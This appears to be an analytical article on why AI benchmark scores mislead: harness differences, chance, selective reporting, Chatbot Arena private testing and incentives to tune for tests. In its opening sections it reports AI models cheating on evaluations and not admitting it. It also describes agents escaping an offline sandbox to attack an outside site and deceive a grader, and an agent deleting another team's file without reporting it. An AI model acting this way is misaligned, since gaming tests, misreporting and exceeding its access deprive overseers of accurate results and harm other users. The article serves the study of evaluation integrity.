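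The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its own hacking tests had tried to cheat. Still, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, to the institute's knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results, because staff read the records and remove such cases. Scores can therefore be sound even when models often try to cheat, provided that someone checks. Asking the models isn't enough, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

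Some attempts involve systems outside the test environment. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic grader.

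### Consequences for a public ranking

In mid-June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the projects' change histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, then rose from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73 and behind Claude Fable 5 at 77.

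Datacurve estimated that Claude Opus models got 18% to 25% of their SWE-Bench Pro passes by copying from change histories. Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with a rival test, but Artificial Analysis also concluded that models had copied. Still, the new ranking doesn't measure how much the copying mattered, because the firm changed the tasks at the same time and GPT-5.5 had done unusually badly on SWE-Bench Pro, scoring 31 points compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. OpenAI reported 58.6% for the model on that benchmark at launch, so something other than its rivals' copying probably lowered the score.

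### How far models differ

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work. It tests each of 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, repeats each variant five times, and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they don't enter training data.

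In one scenario, an agent has to free up storage space shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Cheating here includes tampering with a grader, overstepping a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
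| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Models with published parameters | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are uncertain. Faisal's range for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is too wide to separate it from its nearest rivals, but Opus 5.5 clearly cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently in real use.

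Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and some of the strongest models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's results. Rogero (2026), however, argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do so in more sophisticated ways. Rogero wrote this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development. AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal. That could reconcile Rogero's view with the other results, since a developer can make a model better at finding shortcuts and also less inclined to take them.

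A company that compares two agents on a benchmark with loopholes cannot assume that cheating raises both scores equally. If one agent cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 50%, the second may score higher even if it is the weaker agent.

### When the grader is a model

Many tasks have no answer key or test program. A benchmark of essays or medical advice needs someone to read the answers, but people are slow and expensive, so benchmark makers often use a language model instead. The model may score each answer against written criteria or choose the better of two.

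Such a grader can respond to features that have little to do with quality. Length is an obvious one. A longer answer often contains more useful material, so a grader that has learned to prefer good answers may also favour long ones that add nothing. A confident tone or neat formatting can have the same effect. Suppose the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B) - b(\ell_A - \ell_B)}},$$

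where $q$ is an answer's quality, $\ell$ is its length in hundreds of words and $b$ is the strength of the bias toward length. If $b$ is 0.2 and the answers are equally good, one that is 300 words longer wins 65% of the time. A developer who notices this can gain 15 points by making the model wordier. An evaluator can estimate $b$ from many comparisons and correct for it, but has to know which feature to look for.

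In research cited by Cole and colleagues, model graders also favoured their own outputs, missed errors in code and changed their verdicts because of text inserted into an answer. Kouremetis and colleagues mention an extreme case in which researchers scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a model grader, with a "null model" that did none of the tasks but exploited the template that presents answers to the grader.

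A model grader is more dependable when the question is narrow and the evidence is plain. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used one to look for cheating on programming problems and found it highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Model graders do worse on long records. Dreadnode's judge overlooked signs of cheating in runs of more than 100 messages, so the team added the automatic search and the human check. The judge was also an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six of the 22 models it judged came from Anthropic. It showed no obvious sign of favoring them, since Anthropic's models had the highest average rate of cheating when there was no rule against it.

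OWE-Bench avoids these problems by not using model graders. It runs the submitted programs, compares shapes or simulates flights, and calculates the score from the results. This works for aircraft designs, but nobody has an equivalent simulator for judging the quality of an essay.

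## Unequal test conditions, chance and selective reporting

Two scores may not be comparable even if the tasks are sound and no model cheats, because whoever runs a test also chooses the harness, the number of attempts and which results to publish. In early September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within a few days, each with a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these figures come from more than one experiment, although they look like a leaderboard.

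### One week of launch tables

Each company ran its own new model and took many of the other figures from rivals' announcements or public leaderboards. Anthropic acknowledges this in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Marie does not object to quoting a public result obtained under the same conditions. He objects that the new model may get the latest harness and a careful search for good settings, while its rivals are represented by older or less careful runs.

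The tables that Anthropic published, those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and those in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* sometimes give the same model very different scores on what appears to be the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model tested | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
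| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% | none |

Some of the gaps come from differences in testing described in footnotes. On OSWorld, Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading, while OpenAI used the official settings on a subset that works offline. On HealthBench, OpenAI reran the Claude models with a correction for answer length. In that comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, more than five points ahead of Fable 5.1. The lead would be 1.3 points with Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5.1.

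Meta's AutomationBench figures for its two rivals are about twice as high as Anthropic's, so Meta probably used a different version or scoring rule. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6% in Meta's table, slightly behind Opus 5. A reader who compared Muse's score with Anthropic's 31.4% for Fable 5.1 would wrongly conclude that Muse was far ahead.

A few sentences in the prompt can also affect a score. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, fails any patch that changes a file outside the task, even if the change is helpful. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files, and reported 64.5% on the larger version of the test, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had found that asking Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced its out-of-scope edits, but it ran the model without that request for the published score. The 0.9-point lead could easily come from the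 prompt, although OpenAI notes that its instructions resemble those in Codex, its programming product, and that it didn't optimise them for the test.

### How far the harness can move a score

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. OpenAI listed this score in a table next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison spread widely and that TNW itself had published it without mentioning that the models ran in different harnesses.

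OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

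The benchmark's makers then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness with OpenAI's memory features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, harness with memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
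| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

In OpenAI's table, Astra beat Sol by 92 points. When both models ran in the standard harness, Astra still won by 55 points, so the harness accounted for the other 37, less than half of the difference.

The number of attempts a harness allows can also have a large effect on scores. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A harness can also run several attempts in parallel and submit only one. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified for ordinary runs and 80.2% when the harness made several attempts at each task, discarded patches that broke existing tests and let a scoring model choose among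 the rest.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the tasks are long and the models are about equally strong. They write $B(M,H)$ for the score of model $M$ in harness $H$ and compare two variances:

$$HV(M) = \mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)].$$

On SWE-Bench Pro, one model's score varied more between two harnesses than the scores of six leading models varied within one. The six models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness called SEAL. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved from SEAL to Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

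### A controlled comparison

Such examples are hard to interpret because most of them compare single runs, and scores vary between runs of the same setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Some harnesses also score badly because the evaluator connected them poorly to the benchmark. The paper cites another study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

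Liu and Han therefore compared changing the harness with rerunning the same test. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions, special tools for editing files and automatic compaction. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Liu and Han also cut off the internet, because in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

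The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified four of the models solved. Each number is a separate run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

No harness was best for every model. In the typical comparison, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of these tasks, and rerunning the tasks altered about the same share. On 445 easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

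Some combinations did differ clearly. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, apparently because it didn't let the model continue after a reply hit the length limit. But it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. A harness's results with one model may therefore be a poor guide to its results with another.

Larger comparisons also find that the model usually matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and estimates that the gap between the best and worst model is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. This is compatible with the claim by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, which covers only models of similar strength. In Liu and Han's table, HY4-Preview beats DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent and loses to it in OpenCode,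 although with only 45 tasks, chance could explain part of the reversal. No harness in the table puts either model ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

Stronger models may also depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, found that better models' scores varied less between harnesses on its more lenient success measure (a correlation of −0.73). The pattern disappeared when only full credit counted.

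Mature harnesses for the same kind of work therefore seem fairly interchangeable for most models, but a harness that removes something a model relies on, such as its memory, can change the score completely. Liu and Han's three harnesses all let a model work roughly as its developers expected, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did not.

### What equal terms could mean

ARC Prize defends its standard harness as fair because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. But a shared harness can favour a model that trained in it. Willison quotes Meta's announcement that it "co-trained Muse Spark 1.2 with Muse Code", the company's own harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. Running every model in every harness would reveal such effects, but it multiplies the cost of evaluation. Zhang,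 Xu and colleagues accept that design as an alternative.

Buyers may care more about what they get for the same money. On CursorBench, a programming test from the software company Cursor, Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% for $5.69. A table of scores alone would show a near tie. Costs also depend on the harness. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. Companies can also change their prices at any time, which would change a ranking based on equal cost even if the models stayed the same.

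A third approach is to show each model at its best. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that, for the first Muse Spark, the company ran every model at its highest effort and used the higher of each rival's published score and its own measurement. This is generous to rivals, but more effort doesn't always improve results. Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort, because at higher settings it made more unrequested changes. Showing each model at its best therefore requires searching for its best settings, which companies are better placed to do for their own models.

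Sometimes evaluators must decide which version of a model to test. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse and is the only version most customers can use. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos, a gap that only the safeguards and chance can explain. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the earlier Fable 5 because it refused some questions or passed them to a weaker model. A test of the product should count those refusals, but they make the model's underlying ability harder to measure.

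ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results from both its harnesses. That seems better than choosing one, because the standard result is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, while the other is closer to what a customer would get.

### Comparing models with people

Comparing AI models with people raises the same problem, because human scores also depend on who takes the test and under what conditions. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level.

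ARC Prize writes that people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be true, since a game counts as solvable if some people solve it, while the average includes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the choice of figure matters because GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% is far below 100% and fairly close to 48%.

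GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline excluded people who gave up, which made it harder to beat. But people received a bonus for finishing, not for using fewer actions, so a different bonus might have led them to use fewer. The models were not told how the test would score them either.

Equal conditions are hard to define here too. People remember their plans between moves, which is a good argument for letting a model keep its reasoning. But ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, which it used to build maze solvers and search tools for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, or a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

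Making costs equal is even harder. ARC Prize calculates that a human attempt at a game cost about $12.78 in pay, or 0.067 cents if we count only the electricity that would power a brain for that long. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second. An employer deciding whether to use a person or a model would look at the first, while a scientist comparing how efficiently brains and computers learn might prefer the second.

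### How much is chance

Even under identical conditions, a score depends on which items happen to be in the test. If a model would solve a share $p$ of all possible items and the test contains $n$ independent ones, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the uncertainty is roughly 3.5 points either way. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 4.1 points for a model that scores 74%. Muse Spark 1.3's lead of 1.3 points over GPT-6 Astra is much too small to show that Muse Spark is the better model.

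Repeating a benchmark's tasks makes its scores more precise, but less so than adding new tasks. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. If the 700 attempts had been at 700 different tasks, the standard error would be 1.9 points, but Anthropic puts it at 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it tested. It is higher because a model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so another attempt at one of those tasks adds little information.

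On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For two independent samples of 500 items, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.749 \times 0.251}{500} + \frac{0.809 \times 0.191}{500}} \approx 5.1 \text{ points},$$

so the 6-point rise just exceeds what chance would plausibly produce.

Both systems took the same 500 items, however, and comparing them item by item gives a sharper answer. Items that both solved or both failed say nothing about which is better. Suppose the new system solved $b$ items that the old one failed, and the old one solved $c$ that the new one failed. The difference between their scores is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

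$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

A 6-point rise means that the new system gained 30 more items than it lost ($b - c = 30$). If it gained 40 and lost 10, the margin is 2.7 points. If it gained 70 and lost 40, the margin is 4.1. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 173 items and the margin would return to 5.1 points. In practice, items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so the margin is usually smaller.

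Comparing two runs task by task can reduce the uncertainty about the difference between them. Qwen3.8-27B solved 78.2% of Liu and Han's 445 easier tasks in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. Compared task by task, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 1.0 points, and it would be nearly twice as wide if the runs were treated as independent. Outsiders can make a task-by-task comparison only if both developers publish which items their systems solved, and launch tables give only totals.

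The rise on SWE-bench Verified was therefore probably not just luck. But the calculation compares whole systems, so some of the gain may have come from better harnesses, and it can't rule out memorised answers. It also doesn't account for a record being the highest of many scores.

Long tables of results also make it more likely that some differences are due to chance. OpenAI's launch page has 40 rows of results. If two equally good models took 40 unrelated tests, about two of the differences would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level by chance.

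### Picking the best of many

When a developer publishes the highest of several scores, the part due to luck can be calculated. Suppose $k$ versions are equally good and each score contains independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score then exceeds the true level by an average of

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} k\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx,$$

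where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This comes to 0.56 standard errors for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for a hundred. The inflation grows slowly, but even a few versions produce a noticeable amount.

When all versions take the same fixed test, picking the best one inflates the score less than the standard error above suggests. An easy or hard set of items affects every version alike, so only the variation between runs remains. Liu and Han cite standard deviations of just over 1.5 points for reruns on SWE-bench Verified, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 3 points too high.

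### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena is a website, founded in 2023, that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site uses these votes to estimate a score $R$ for each model, on a scale where

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

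A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, not counting ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To identify unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 contests from the site, including the anonymous models' answers when asked who they were. They found that some companies had tested many versions privately and could choose which one to publish. Between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

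To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their own company, Cohere, without telling the Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The uncertainty on each score was about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce this 17-point gap. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce, so voters probably did prefer one version.

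If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and had received about as many votes as the Aya models, the highest-scoring one would have been rated roughly 22 points too high. That is only about three extra wins in every hundred votes, but it could lift a model several places in a crowded part of the ranking. Singh and colleagues' simulations show larger gains, although their paper is inconsistent about the size. In one passage, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

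Companies also differed in how much they could learn from the Arena's users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published parameters but without fully open data and code together received 29.7%. Some models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, but no model from Reka, a small company, appeared in more than 3.3%. Companies that ran their own models saw every prompt users sent to those models, while developers whose models ran on someone else's service could request only 20% of the data from their models' contests.

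Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, where GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%.

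The paper's abstract reports the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a "112%" gain. This gain comes from training on Arena data, not from choosing the best of several versions. It is a relative increase in wins as judged by another model, so it doesn't mean that an Arena score would double. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, which suggests that the training didn't improve general knowledge, though the model may have become better at answering the sort of prompts that people write on the site.

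Singh and colleagues also criticise how the Arena retires models. The site listed 47 as retired, but they found 205 that it had almost stopped showing. If users' interests change after a model disappears, its old results are no longer comparable with newer ones, and in a simulation with four models this changed the ranking. The Arena had retired most models of both kinds, 80% of closed ones and 88% to 89% of open ones.

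Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the Arena that its model appeared too rarely. They disclose this in the paper. They asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

### The Llama 4 episode and the Arena's reply

In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version people could download came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they promised stricter rules.

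Meta denied that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Doing so doesn't contradict Meta's denial, because it requires no training on test sets. Suppose one version scores 80% on programming and 60% on conversation, while another scores 60% on programming and 80% on conversation. A table that reports only the better score on each benchmark shows 80% for both, though neither version scores 80% on both.

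The Arena's operators disputed several claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They said that they publish a score only for the version a company releases, and that the simulation counted real differences in quality as an unfair advantage. If a company tests ten versions and releases the best, users do get a better model. The operators also put open models' share of votes at 40.9%, compared with 8.9% for fully open models in the study. That disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the study's figures add up to 38.6% once models with published parameters are included.

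The operators have a point about quality, since the simulated gains are larger than luck alone would produce and must partly reflect real differences between versions. The effect of luck also shrinks as a released model collects new votes. But a version that won because its style pleased Arena voters will keep winning there, even if it is no better at anything else. Companies allowed to test more versions have more chances to find such a style.

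In 2025 the site began correcting its main text ranking for the length and formatting of answers by default. This removes some of the reward for style, but the correction covers only features that the operators thought to measure. The site changed its name to Arena in January 2026 and continued to rank models by paired votes. Unreleased models still appeared under code names, so private testing continued after the criticism.

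### Benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect

Outsiders could collect enough data from the Arena to notice a problem, but they cannot do this for the internal benchmarks on which companies also report results. Ganhotra gives the example of Expert-SWE, on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not disclose what the benchmark contained or how it was checked. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 included a similar internal programming test, with only an older Claude model for comparison.

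Eight of the 40 rows in OpenAI's GPT-6 launch tables are labelled "internal". GPT-6 Astra had the best result in all eight, and four of them included no other company's model. On five public benchmarks or indexes in the same tables, at least one Claude model beat Astra, so OpenAI was willing to print unfavourable results. Meta even published results from an internal instruction-following test on which its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.8%, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

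Winning every internal test that a company publishes is weak evidence that its model is better, because outsiders don't know how many other tests the company ran. If a company compares its model with an equally good one on 16 internal tests, its own will score higher on about eight by chance. The company could then publish only those eight results, all with accurate scores.

Internal tests can still be useful, because a company may know better than anyone what its customers do. CursorBench draws on real use of Cursor's programming software. Cursor measured Fable 5.1's score itself, so Anthropic had no control over the grading. But Cursor also sells its own model, Composer 2.5, which it advertised in May 2026 with a score on the same benchmark.

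## Why companies that build models prefer favourable tests

Every developer has to divide its engineers' time and its computing budget between improving a model and raising its score on particular tests. Customers and investors see the score, but usually not how the developer got it. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem. Someone who faces a test has limited effort and will put it into anything that helps them pass, including things the test was never meant to reward.

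Suppose a unit of effort spent on real quality raises both the model's quality and its score by $a$ points, while the same effort spent on tuning for the test raises only the score, by $g$ points. A share $\lambda$ of customers try the model and pay for its quality, and the rest pay for the score. Tuning then earns more than real improvement whenever

$$(1-\lambda)\,g > a.$$

If tuning a model to a benchmark raises its score twice as fast as improving the model does, the company gains more from tuning unless at least half its customers test the model themselves. If tuning raises the score no faster, the company never gains more from it, even if no customers run their own tests.

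Godey and colleagues at Inria faced this trade-off with their Gaperon models. They selected training pages for good writing instead of educational content. A model grader tended to rate the resulting models' text above that of similar-sized rivals in both French and English, but the models trailed most of the leading models of their size on benchmarks.

### Two companies and one leaderboard

Competition makes the temptation harder to resist. Suppose companies A and B sell similar models, and each can either work only on quality or tune for the test. The table gives their profits, with A's first.

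| | B works on quality | B tunes |
|---|---|---|
| **A works on quality** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **A tunes** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B works on quality, company A earns 7 by tuning for the benchmark and 5 by working on quality. If B tunes, A earns 4 by tuning and 2 by working on quality. A earns 2 more by tuning in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both tune and earn 4. If both had worked on quality, each would have earned 5 and customers would have had better models.

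An expected penalty above 2 reverses the outcome, because each company then earns more by being honest, whatever the other does. The expected penalty is the loss from getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If outsiders catch one case in ten, the loss has to exceed 20, or four times what an honest company earns. A smaller penalty reduces profits but doesn't change what the companies do. With an expected penalty of 1, both still tune, and each earns 3.

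Companies that release model after model could also discipline each other, by starting to tune as soon as a rival does and never stopping. If a company values each release at $\delta$ times the one before it, permanent honesty beats tuning once and facing retaliation when

$$\frac{5}{1-\delta} \geq 7 + \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least two-thirds. But the threat works only if companies can tell when a rival has tuned, and from the outside tuning looks much like ordinary progress.

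The result depends on the payoffs. If customers noticed tuning quickly, so that a company tuning alone earned 4 instead of 7, neither company would have a reason to start, though if both were already tuning, neither would gain by stopping on its own.

### Choosing how much to contaminate

Godey and colleagues wrote down a similar game for contamination, in which developers choose an amount instead of a yes or no. Each developer picks a level $c$ between 0 and 1, which stands for how much test material enters its training data. If its rivals' average level is $r$, any $c$ above 0 earns it

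$$m(c - r) - \alpha c - \beta p(c) - \gamma,$$

while staying clean earns it $-mr$. The first term is the benefit of scoring above rivals. The second is the damage to the model's other abilities. The third is the penalty for getting caught, $\beta$, times the probability $p(c)$ of getting caught, and $\gamma$ is a fixed cost of contaminating at all.

A developer can't change what its rivals do, so $r$ affects its payoff but not its best choice. If $m \leq \alpha$, contamination costs at least as much as it gains, and every developer keeps its data clean. If $m > \alpha$, each developer adds test material until the extra risk cancels the extra benefit, at the level $c^*$ where

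$$\beta p'(c^*) = m - \alpha,$$

provided that the gain, $(m-\alpha)c^* - \beta p(c^*)$, at least covers the fixed cost $\gamma$. (This also requires the risk of detection to grow faster as contamination increases. Otherwise one of the extremes, 0 or 1, is the best choice.)

For example, let $p(c) = c^2$, $m = 3$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Every developer then chooses $c^* = 0.25$. Their score advantages cancel out, and each ends up with −0.6, compared with 0 if all had avoided contamination. Doubling the penalty to 8 halves the contamination. Once the penalty passes 10, the gain no longer covers the fixed cost, and contamination drops from 0.1 straight to zero.

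Godey and colleagues think the field is probably in the contaminated state, because developers get more credit for benchmark results than for good writing and no method reliably identifies mild contamination. They did not estimate any of the quantities in the game, so this is a judgement. The game applies even if nobody cheats on purpose. A developer that never looks for test items in its data in effect accepts some contamination. Many developers also use quality filters that happen to favour exam-like pages, and Godey and colleagues see little public-relations reason for them to stop.

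### A simulated market

Scores can also diverge from usefulness without any contamination. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market over 40 monthly rounds, with language models playing six AI companies, a regulator and several kinds of investor. The news media and 51 groups of customers follow fixed rules. Each company's model has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work, and the company decides how to divide its budget among research, safety and product development.

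Each benchmark weights these six abilities differently, and companies have to infer the weights from their models' scores. Customers choose models partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on how well a model performs at the abilities they need. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. On average, the 13 benchmarks weight reasoning and coding more heavily than customers do, so a company that uses the scores to guide its investment develops the wrong mix of abilities for its customers.

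They then made all the benchmarks private. The gap shrank on ten of them but grew on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the simulation, making a test private also changes its weights somewhat, to represent the ways in which hidden questions differ from the ones developers prepare for. For abilities $\mathbf{c}$, the score changes by

$$\mathbf{c} \cdot (\mathbf{w}_{\text{private}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{public}}).$$

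Suppose a model's ability is 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. A clinical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% gives it 60.5%. If the private version weights them equally, the same model gets 65%. Something like this happened in the simulation, where the benchmarks as a group had rewarded reasoning more than knowledge. The companies' models had therefore become better at reasoning, and the private clinical test gave it more weight.

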